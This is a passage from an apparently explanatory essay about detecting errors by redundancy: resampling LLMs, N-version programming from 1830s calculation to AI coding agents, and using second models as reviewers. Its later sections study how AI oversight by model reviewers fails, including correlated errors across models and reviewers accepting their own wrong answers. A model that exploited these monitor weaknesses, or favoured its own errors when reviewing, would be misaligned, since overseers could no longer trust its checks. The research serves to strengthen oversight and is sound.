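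Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy separately on errors that were the same in every sample. On science questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.88 for inconsistent errors but 0.46 for consistent ones, which is worse than guessing. This happens because a consistent error has an entropy of about zero, while some right answers vary a little and have higher entropy.

Rephrasing the question can break up some of this agreement. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) repeated questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had got wrong, using different wordings and several instructions and temperature settings. With about ten wordings, 62 per cent of the wrong answers were corrected at least once. But a typical question of this kind got a right answer in only 13 to 17 per cent of the wordings, so a vote would usually still have chosen a wrong answer.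 Rephrasing is useful because disagreement between the answers gives a person a reason to check them.

Another 36 per cent of the errors persisted in every version. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction that included "If uncertain, say: I don't know", that share fell to 4 per cent, because the models expressed uncertainty at least once on most of those questions. Such an instruction is easy to add to any repeated check. Seven detection methods based on uncertainty missed, on average, half of the errors that remained.

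Without that instruction, the same methods missed only about a third of the persistent errors, which seems to conflict with Tan's result. The definitions explain much of the difference. Tan's group counted only cases where the model gave the same wrong answer every time, whereas Kim's group counted any case where no answer was right. Wrong answers that differ from each other still produce high entropy. Confusingly, Farquhar's group uses "confabulation" for wrong answers that change from run to run, while Kim's group uses it for errors that survive every rephrasing.

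Changing the order of the options is another way to vary a multiple-choice question. According to Althoubi, when Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the most common answer fell from 50 to 29 per cent, so some of the earlier agreement came from a preference for certain positions. After a shuffle, the comparator has to match the text of the options, not their letters.

### Fewer errors, but more alike

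Models that reason at length before answering make fewer errors, but the errors that remain are harder to catch by asking again. Althoubi tested this by running the same Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. He measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. Reasoning raised this rate in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five tests. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 38 to 51 per cent on a mathematics test and from 65 to 77 per cent on hard science questions.

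Reasoning also left far fewer questions that the model usually got wrong. Averaged over the ten comparisons, fewer than half the answers were right on 37 per cent of questions with reasoning off and 14 per cent with it on. The two effects roughly cancelled out for voting. On the mathematics test, a vote among eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning is still clearly worth having for somebody checking an answer, but two matching answers are weaker evidence than they would be if the wrong answers varied more.

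### Does determinism hide risk?

All of these methods depend on variation in the model's answers, and Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* against making deterministic output the default. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and a test that looks at one answer per prompt can't reveal the others. The paper reports that such tests underestimate how often models produce dangerous output, because some failures appear only when a tester draws many samples and varies the prompt.

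If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt in 1 per cent of runs, a single run has a 99 per cent chance of missing it. In 300 runs with different seeds, the chance of finding it at least once is about 95 per cent. A developer who tests only at temperature zero might never find it, although users running the model at higher temperatures would.

Repeatable runs are useful after a model has answered, when an auditor investigating a harmful answer needs to reproduce it, or an engineer needs to know whether a changed result came from a new version of the software or from chance. Joshi and colleagues themselves call bitwise determinism extremely valuable for debugging, regression testing (checking that an update hasn't broken anything) and some scientific audits. Users may need consistency too, as Pinhanez and colleagues point out that in many countries, a company that gives customers different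 answers to the same question may be liable for deception or discrimination.

A deterministic server can still give different answers to the same question, so the two sides are less opposed than the argument suggests. If the server repeats its output exactly for a given seed, a tester can run 300 seeds, get the full range of answers and reproduce any of them later. Joshi's argument is good against testing a model only at temperature zero, but weak against batch-invariant kernels, which remove only the variation caused by server load. That variation is a poor guide to whether the model is likely to be wrong.

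A saved seed is less useful for testing a fix. Retraining changes the logits, so the same seed can produce a different answer even if the harmful one is still just as likely. The developer has to sample the new model with many seeds and compare how often the old and new models give the harmful answer.

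## Comparing several programs written to one specification

Doing a calculation in two different ways can catch a design mistake that EDVAC's identical adders would have shared. The idea is older than electronic computers. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, quotes the science writer Dionysius Lardner, who recommended in 1834 that "separate and independent computers", meaning people who did calculations, repeat a calculation, preferably by different methods. In 1837 Charles Babbage proposed a similar check for his planned calculating machine. He would rearrange the formula, prepare a second set of cards and run both sets. If the results agreed, he thought, "we may then be quite secure" that they were right.

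### Two circuits built differently

Mitra and McCluskey, in *Which Concurrent Error Detection Scheme to Choose?*, simulated pairs of small logic circuits to see how much a difference in design helps detect errors. In each diverse pair, the second circuit computed the opposite of every output and then inverted it. For example, one circuit might compute "A and B" directly, while the other computes "not A or not B" and inverts the result. The two circuits use different gates and wires but produce the same output when neither has a fault.

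The simulations put a fault in one circuit, such as a wire stuck at 0, and then looked for the fault in the other circuit that would make errors hardest to detect. In an identical pair, the worst case is the same wire failing in both circuits. Both then give the same wrong outputs, so the comparison detects none of them. In the diverse pairs, the comparison still detected between 30 and 70 per cent of the wrong outputs on average, depending on the circuit. The diverse pairs needed between 4 per cent less and 7 per cent more chip area than identical ones.

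Mitra and McCluskey suggest combining diverse circuits for the logic with parity for the registers, which is close to what UNIVAC did. But both circuits in a pair came from the same table of correct outputs, so a mistake in the table would appear in both, however different their wiring.

### N-version programming

Vacuum tubes wear out, but a program's faults are mistakes that somebody made in writing it, and every copy contains them. In the 1970s Avizienis and his colleague Liming Chen, at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), therefore proposed N-version programming. Several people or teams write programs to one specification without consulting each other, and a comparator checks the results against each other while the programs run. With two programs it can only report a disagreement, but with three or more it can select a result by vote.

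The comparator has to allow for harmless variation, because two correct programs may round differently or one may print an extra space. Avizienis wants the specification to list the differences the comparator should ignore. He also wants strict rules to keep the teams apart. A coordinating team answers the teams' questions in writing and keeps every message, so investigators can later find out how two teams made the same mistake.

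Engineers soon used the method in aircraft and railway signalling. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention the Airbus A310, in which two programs on different microprocessors controlled the wing slats and flaps. If the outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected and backup procedures took over. On railways around Gothenburg, Sweden, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Two programs were enough in both cases because each system could respond safely to a disagreement.

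### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

People who estimated the reliability of such systems usually assumed that the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote their own version of the same program, part of an imaginary missile defence system. The program took up to 100 points from a radar, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produced 241 results, and a version failed a test if any result differed from that of a carefully tested reference program.

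In an earlier experiment with this task, rounding differences had made correct programs seem to fail. Knight and Leveson therefore gave every student the same function for comparing numbers, which ignored very small differences. Each program also had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

The programs were reliable individually. In a million further tests, six of them never failed, and the average program failed about 700 times. But on 1,255 tests at least two programs failed, and on two of those tests eight did. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, at least two would have failed together on only about 126 tests. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

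Four programs made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it can when precision is limited. Angles of 0.5 and 1 degree have cosines of about 0.99996 and 0.99985, so a function that ignores differences beyond the third decimal place would treat the angles as equal. Some students tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one point was zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also means a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed in all 37 of those cases.

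The most important figure for duplicate checking is how often two programs fail together. According to the published counts, an average pair did so on about 13 tests in a million, compared with about 0.4 if failures had been independent. Comparing two programs would therefore have missed at most one failure in 54, rather than the one in about 1,900 expected under independence. The assumption of independence would have been badly wrong, but a check that exposes 98 per cent of failures is still very useful.

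### The objections

Some advocates of N-version programming rejected the result. Avizienis argued that the experiment had measured a "casual programming process" rather than N-version programming, because the paper documented no strict rules for isolating the programmers. He and his former students also objected that the task was too small and the 200 acceptance tests too few. Their own experiment at UCLA seemed to have gone better. Six teams wrote a program for landing an airliner, each in a different programming language. Among the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

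Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), answered that they had followed the published definition of N-version programming, that some of their programmers were 3,000 miles apart, and that UCLA had also used students. The UCLA study had counted identical faults, but the question was how often programs failed on the same input, which different faults can also cause. UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, so it left the teams less room to differ than the short specification for the missile task did. More testing was not an obvious remedy either, since people who design tests may overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

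Their best answer was a replication by a NASA-led group that included one of the critics. The group collected the same kind of data on 20 other programs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that when two programs fail in different ways, the system doesn't have to accept a wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that can't produce an answer has still failed. That is true for an aircraft that must keep flying, but when the purpose is to detect errors, a visible disagreement is a success. The distinction seems to have made little difference in their experiment. When they repeated the votes on each of the 241 results separately, the outcome was the same, which suggests that programs failing together usually got the same results wrong.

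### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why programmers who have never met can fail on the same inputs. Imagine everybody who might have written the program. For each input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the share of these people whose programs would fail on it. If we pick two of the programs at random, the chance that both fail on that input is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all inputs gives

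$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

where $E$ is the average over inputs and $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance. Independence would give only the first term, the average failure rate squared. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice random pairs fail together more often than independence predicts. The students' experience fits this explanation. When Knight and Leveson asked them which parts of the task had been hardest, they gave surprisingly similar answers.

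Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard. Half of all programs fail on each hard input, and none fail on the rest. The average program then fails on 0.5 per cent of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.5 per cent of 0.5 per cent, or 0.0025 per cent. Instead, both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.25 per cent of all inputs, or 100 times as many. In the joint-failure formula, this is an error correlation of about 0.5. Comparing two programs would still expose at least half of each one's failures. A majority vote of three would be no more reliable than a single program, because it would also fail on half of the hard inputs.

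On an input where 60 per cent of programs fail, a majority vote of three fails about 65 per cent of the time, and adding more programs raises that rate. Eckhardt and Lee think such inputs are unlikely to be common. They also consider a milder hypothetical case, in which no input causes more than a tenth of programs to fail and the average program fails twice in 10,000 runs. A vote of five then cuts the failure rate about 100-fold, compared with more than 100,000-fold if the programs failed independently. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

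The formula describes pairs drawn at random. Two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs and so never fail together, whereas programs that failed independently would sometimes do so. Such a pair is hard to find, and asking programmers to use different methods or programming languages is an attempt to create one.

### Three ordinary programs or one good one

*Reasoning about the Reliability* calls the usual pessimism about these experiments somewhat unfair, since diverse programs can bring considerable benefits without failing independently. For example, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that a vote of three of the students' programs failed on average about 37 times in a million tests, 19 times less often than a single program, which failed about 700 times. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would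 have failed about once in a million tests. In the NASA programs, a vote of three cut the failure rate by a factor of 2 to 64, depending on which sensor faults the experimenters simulated.

The money for three programs could instead pay for one better program. Les Hatton argued in 1997 that three ordinary programs were the better investment, and that their advantage would grow as programs improved. Littlewood and colleagues checked the second claim by removing the students' worst programs one at a time. The benefit of voting first fell to 7-fold and later rose as high as 92-fold. In the NASA data, though, the benefit was smallest in the conditions where single programs were most reliable. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that nobody could count on Hatton's trend, which seems right because both sets of figures are erratic.

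The benefit of using several programs is hardest to measure in the systems where it matters most. According to Knight and Leveson, American regulators' requirements for critical aircraft systems amount to no more than one failure in a billion hours (about 114,000 years). Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at such low failure rates, no experiment can justify assuming that the programs fail independently.

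### The same task with AI programmers

Cost was the other obstacle to N-version programming. The students averaged about 48 hours each on a fairly short program. An AI coding agent, a language model with tools for writing and running code, can produce another version cheaply.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the missile task to five agent systems running 23 models between them. Each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, for a total of 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed a 200-test screen and were then tested on a million random inputs.

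| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | About 700 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected number if failures were independent | About 126 | 115 |
| Average failures of a vote of three | 37 | 131 |

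The AI programs were probably less diverse than the students' programs, although their joint failures were only 3.7 times the expected number, compared with 10 times for the students'. The count of joint failures treats an input on which two programs fail the same as one on which 16 fail, and 121 pairs of AI programs failed on exactly the same inputs, about as many pairs as a group of 16 programs with identical failures would produce. A vote of three programs can fail only on an input where at least two of them fail. Votes among the AI programs failed on an average of 131 inputs, so an average pair must have failed together on at least 44, compared with 13 for the students' programs.

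The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller one may contain them. For example, the circle through (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain all three points. If the given radius is 6, a program with this fault wrongly reports that the points don't fit. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this one looks to me like an ordinary mistake in geometry.

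Changing the programming language didn't prevent the agents from making the same mistakes. In 146 pairs, the two programs were written in different languages and both had failures, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Using different agent systems made little difference either.

Voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues call the strongest evidence yet that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Most of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which accounts for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for a single program would be about 173. Voting was still useful against that program, because it had passed all 200 acceptance tests and nobody would have known to avoid it. But all 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the screen got through the million inputs without a failure,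 so any one of them would have done as well as the best vote.

The experiment covers one task, with one program for each combination of model and language. A new set of programs would give different counts. The specification is about 40 years old, so the models' training data may include it or discussions of its pitfalls.

### Votes among programs from 12 models

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems instead of one task. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages from three kinds of prompt, and five samples of each combination gave about 200,000 programs. About 41 per cent of these failed at least one of three basic tests and were not counted.

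Voting raised the average reliability of the remaining programs only from 0.88 to 0.90 with three programs and to 0.91 with five. Nogueira and colleagues compare this gain with the gain they would expect if the programs failed independently. Votes of three achieved 43 per cent of the expected gain and votes of five achieved 44 per cent, which implies that reliability would have risen to about 0.95 if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs in a vote came from the same model, votes of three achieved 27 per cent and votes of five achieved 24 per cent.

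Varying the language or the prompt helped less than varying the model. Votes among three programs achieved 37 per cent of the possible gain when the programs were all in one language and 44 per cent when the languages differed. The figures were 41 per cent with the same prompt and 44 per cent with different prompts, even though one prompt asked for an unconventional solution. For someone who wants a second program, using a different model is therefore a better first step than changing the language or the prompt.

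The benchmark for independence assumes that all tests are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee's formula shows that when tests vary in difficulty, some of the shortfall would appear even between programs with nothing else in common. The programs did share more failures on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size.

Programs with the same mistake didn't always fail on the same inputs. On a problem about how values on a grid were connected, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, when the answer depended on the layout. This kind of shared fault harms duplicate checking the least, because the programs still disagree on some inputs.

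A second model can also make the result worse. The most reliable pair of models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS, scored 0.97 in votes of three, while GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98. Nogueira and colleagues advise testing the best single model before paying for several. They didn't test the largest models available at the time and left out problems that most programs got right, so their figures don't show how much voting would help a stronger model on routine tasks.

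### Running the finished programs

A language model may write a different program each time, but a finished program normally gives the same output for the same input. Programs that use random numbers, the time or the internet are exceptions, unless the tester fixes those too. The comparator can therefore often be as strict as EDVAC's. Short programs also take so little computation to run that a tester can compare two of them on a million inputs without running the model again.

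Suppose two models each write a program that decides whether a year is a leap year. The first program checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. The second also applies the rule that years divisible by 100 aren't leap years unless they are divisible by 400. From 1601 to 2000, the programs disagree on 1700, 1800 and 1900. The tester can find these three years without an answer key, and anyone can rerun the programs and get the same results.

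Some harmless variation remains. In the missile task, some of the AI programs compared an angle with a limit slightly below 180 degrees, while others measured the same angle from the other side and used a limit slightly above 180. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the function that ignores small differences could make them disagree near the limit. Ron and colleagues counted these cases as failures, although they consider the specification ambiguous here. If both readings are acceptable, the disagreements are false alarms. Some tasks also have several right answers, such as two equally short routes between the same places. Nogueira and colleagues excluded six problems of this kind.

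Even when two programs agree on a million inputs, both may be wrong. Knight and Leveson describe a common argument that writing two programs lets testers run huge numbers of cases and assume the output is right whenever the programs agree. Their results show why this is risky. If both leap-year programs had left out the rule about centuries, they would have agreed on every year and both been wrong about 1900. The choice of inputs also matters. Even the two different programs agree on every year from 1901 to 2099, because the only century year in that range, 2000, was a leap year.

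## Using a different model as the checker

When AI models wrote the programs, mixing models did more to stop the programs failing together than mixing languages or prompts. A second model can also check answers that aren't programs, such as a diagnosis or a summary of a contract. But people can't run two diagnoses on a million inputs to look for differences, as they can with two programs, so they have to check the answers directly.

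### Answering afresh and reviewing

The second model can answer the same question without seeing the first model's answer, and a comparator then checks whether the two answers match. Alternatively, the second model can act as a reviewer, reading the first model's answer and accepting or rejecting it.

Suppose the first model answers that two and a half hours is 130 minutes. A second model that answers the question without seeing that answer will probably give 150, and the comparator will report a difference. If the second model is instead given the 130 to review, it may work out the right figure and reject the answer, or it may accept 130 as plausible.

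Reviewing avoids most false alarms from harmless variation, because a reviewer can accept a right answer in any wording. It also suits long outputs, since two separately written essays never match. However, seeing the answer can sway the reviewer. Both arrangements can end in false agreement, since two models may give the same wrong answer and a reviewer may accept one.

### How often different models make the same mistake

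*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a leaderboard from Stanford University. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, wrong answers matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choices.

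The 60 per cent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the share of errors that a second model would miss. If the second model is right on half of the questions the first model gets wrong and gives the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of the rest, comparing their answers misses 30 per cent of the first model's errors.

Two models' wrong answers matched more often when the models came from the same company, but accuracy had a larger effect. On HELM, the matching rate was about 2 percentage points higher for models from the same company, and over 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of the effect of accuracy. If the key marks a right answer as wrong, two good models will both give that answer and appear to share an error. Such questions make up a larger share of a good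 model's apparent errors than of a poor model's.

A checker from a different company may not be a different model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim, Garg and their co-authors knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. Two good models often agree simply because both are right, so their measure of similarity removes the agreement expected by chance:

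$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed rate of agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the rate expected for independent models of the same accuracy. Suppose two models each get 80 per cent of four-option questions right. Independent models would both be right on 64 per cent and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3 per cent, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is about 65.3 per cent. If the two models actually agree on 80 per cent, $\kappa$ is 0.147 divided by 0.347, or about 0.42. The full version of $\kappa$ uses the probabilities the models give to each option.

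These leaderboards are old, but newer tests give similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

The same figures are more encouraging for a check that only looks for disagreement. All 15 models failed on only 1.6 per cent of questions, while the best model failed on 9.5 per cent, so at least one other model had the right answer for more than four-fifths of the best model's errors. Comparing its answers with those of the other 14 models would have flagged those questions, along with many that the best model got right.

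Different models' errors are also strongly correlated in forecasting, where answers can be wrong by different amounts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Adding models helps less than you would expect from their number. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine models from seven families (groups of related models, usually from one developer). Each model judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A judgement counted as wrong if it differed from the most common label among 100 people.

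Kohli used a formula from survey statistics to work out how many independent judges would be worth as much as the nine. Score each judge 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose that every judge's score has the same variance, $\sigma^2$, and that every pair of judges has the same error correlation, $r$. The sum of $n$ scores has a variance made up of $n$ terms of $\sigma^2$, one for each judge, and $n(n-1)$ terms of $r\sigma^2$, one for each judge paired with each other judge. Dividing the sum by $n$ to get the average divides the variance by $n^2$:

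$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr)$$

The average of $m$ independent scores has a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes:

$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

The judges' average correlation, $r$, was 0.391, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation can't raise that number above $1/r$, which is about 2.6. Two such judges are worth 1.44 votes, so the second adds less than half a vote.

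If the judges had erred independently, a majority vote would have been right on about 94 per cent of the items. It was right on 72.0 per cent, almost the same as the best single judge's 71.8 per cent. On a similar set of sentence pairs, the vote was right on 77.7 per cent, clearly worse than the best judge's 84.2 per cent. Knight and Leveson's students often failed together because some inputs were hard for everyone. Here, the items that people disagreed on explained only about 7 per cent of the shortfall, so human disagreement may be a poor guide to which items are hard for models.

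Some of the "errors" may have been reasonable minority readings, since Kohli deliberately included sentences that divided people. That can't be the whole explanation, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed.

All nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and 29 of those labels, or 9.1 per cent, were wrong. The number of effective votes doesn't show this error rate. On another 22 items, all nine judges were wrong but disagreed on the label, so comparing their labels would have flagged those items.

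A panel with a similar correlation looked much better at Amazon. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check labels for 12,726 products, for example whether a description supports the colour "silver". The average correlation was 0.36, so the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The majority matched the final label for 95.0 per cent of products, and no single judge did better. Three models with one prompt each scored 91.8 per cent, against 89.9 per cent for one model with three prompts. An expert rechecked 100 unanimous verdicts and agreed with all of them.

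The product labels were probably clearer than Kohli's sentences, but the method also favoured the panel. For 89 per cent of products, Scarinci and colleagues accepted the original label because the majority agreed with it. This gave the majority an advantage over any single judge. The 100 unanimous verdicts also matched the original labels, so they had already passed another check.

### Does another developer help?

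Choosing a model from another developer is the obvious way to get a different checker. On average it does lower the error correlation, but usually not by much:

| Test | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, easier questions from several subjects | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true-or-false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

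In each of the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel, the two models came from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Using a different model makes a bigger difference than using a different developer. In another of Chen's experiments, repeated answers from the best model had an error correlation of 0.80, while six different models of similar accuracy averaged 0.42.

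Gorbett and colleagues tested whether the lower correlation reduces false agreement, in which two models accept the same false claim. They used 15 open models from five families and five sets of claims. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent of the false claims. These figures come from probes, simple classifiers that derive a verdict from a model's activations instead of its written answer. With another type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

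The joint-failure formula shows why the gain was small. About half of the false agreement came from the product of the two error rates and half from the correlation term. Two families had only one model each, so Gorbett and colleagues repeated the comparison without them, which made the two groups of pairs about equally accurate. With the first type of probe, the correlation term fell from 4.9 to 3.8 per cent for pairs from different families, while the product rose from 4.9 to 5.1. False agreement among individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so the choice of pair matters far more than whether the two models come from different families.

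### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect part of it without them, using pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Each model judges the two claims separately. If two models both accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false claim, and nobody needs to know which one it is.

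The method misses other shared errors. Suppose that both models accept the false claim, "larger", in each of these cases:

| First model accepts | Second model accepts | What the verdicts prove without an answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Both claims | Both claims | The models share an error |
| Both claims | Only "larger" | The first model made an error, but the second may be right |
| Only "larger" | Only "larger" | Nothing, because two correct models could give the same pattern for another pair |

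Gorbett and colleagues give an example with 100 such pairs. Two models both accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they both accept the true claim as well. The real rate of false agreement is 10 per cent, but the contradictions prove only 6 per cent. The researchers call this guaranteed minimum the consistency floor.

The floor can be far below the real rate. For the models' written verdicts, corrected for their tendency to answer yes, it accounted for between 30 and 78 per cent of false agreement, depending on the dataset. For probes trained on both claims of each pair, it accounted for between 5 and 77 per cent. A model trained to be consistent may rarely contradict itself, so its floor can be close to zero even if it shares many errors with another model. At least one claim in each pair must also be false, because accepting both is correct if both are true.

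A high floor is therefore a good reason to reject a pair of models, but a low floor isn't evidence that the pair is safe. The test is most useful where contradictory claims are easy to write, as with dates, quantities and yes-or-no facts.

### What makes a reviewer independent

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) distinguishes several ways a reviewer can be independent. The reviewer can work in a session that doesn't contain the conversation behind the answer, review once with no memory of earlier rounds, have a role that isn't subordinate to the model under review, or be a different model, typically from another developer. Song also considers restricting the reviewer's information, for instance by showing it the finished work but not the original request.

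A fresh session is the easiest of these to arrange, but the model still has the same weaknesses. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions about medical images and then check their own answers in a new session. The models accepted 71 per cent of the wrong answers. Each model also reviewed wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had given them. The odds of a model accepting its own wrong answers were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high as the odds of it accepting the others'. If a model had an even chance of accepting another model's wrong answer, it would therefore have a 70 to 90 per cent chance of accepting a comparable one of its own. The models were small, and medical images are hard for them. On general images, the share of wrong answers accepted was 22 to 34 percentage points lower for five models.

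Hiding the original answer doesn't solve the problem either. When Jin and colleagues had the same model answer again from scratch, it repeated the original error, or gave a compatible answer, in 79 per cent of cases. They had more success asking a narrower question about where two answers differ. For example, if the original answer places a shadow in the left lung and a fresh attempt places it in the right, a new session sees the image, but neither answer, and reports which side the shadow is on. The original answer is accepted only if the report supports it. This method accepted 14.6 percentage points fewer wrong answers than the best alternative that hid the original answer.

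Using a different model as the reviewer seems to help more than a fresh session alone. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of tasks. They measured a reviewer's value by its "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all the first model's answers that are right. If the first model is right 70 per cent of the time, and the reviewer accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones, it accepts 63 right answers and 12 wrong ones in every 100. This means 84 per cent of accepted answers are right, a gain of 14 points. A reviewer that accepts everything has a gain of zero, even if the first model is so good that nearly all the reviewer's verdicts are correct.

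Gains were largest when the reviewer came from another family and smallest when a model reviewed itself. Stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept those from other families. A second look by the same model may add little because recent models already check their work as they answer. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96 per cent of answers from Qwen3 models, compared with 1 to 2 per cent for two older families.

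This seems to conflict with Gorbett's finding that the family barely matters, but the tasks were different. Gorbett's models judged claims that neither had written, whereas Lu's reviewers read another model's worked solution, which may be more persuasive when it resembles their own reasoning. Lu's comparison also doesn't control for the first model's ability. A strong reviewer may do well across families partly because many of the other models are weaker and make more obvious mistakes.

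Models from different families can also resemble each other. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51 per cent against Qwen2.5-7B's 41. These correlations don't prove that similarity caused the higher marks.

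### A test with planted errors

Song's experiment provides the most direct evidence for a mixed pair of reviewers. It used 30 pieces of work logged as output from Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, for a total of 150. The reviewers were the same Claude model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. They produced 900 reviews across ten arrangements.

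One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the errors, or 56.7 per cent. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 64, or 42.7 per cent. The difference is statistically significant, but the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 helped because it was a different model or because it was a better reviewer.

The reviewing model's ability seems to have mattered a lot. One GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. On the 29 pieces of work where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also a different model, but it scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work in a fresh session.

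The two reviewers in the mixed pair were far from independent. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If they had been independent, they would have had about 24 errors in common, but they had 35. If each missed error counts as a failure, the correlation between their failures was about 0.31, close to the figures for models answering questions.

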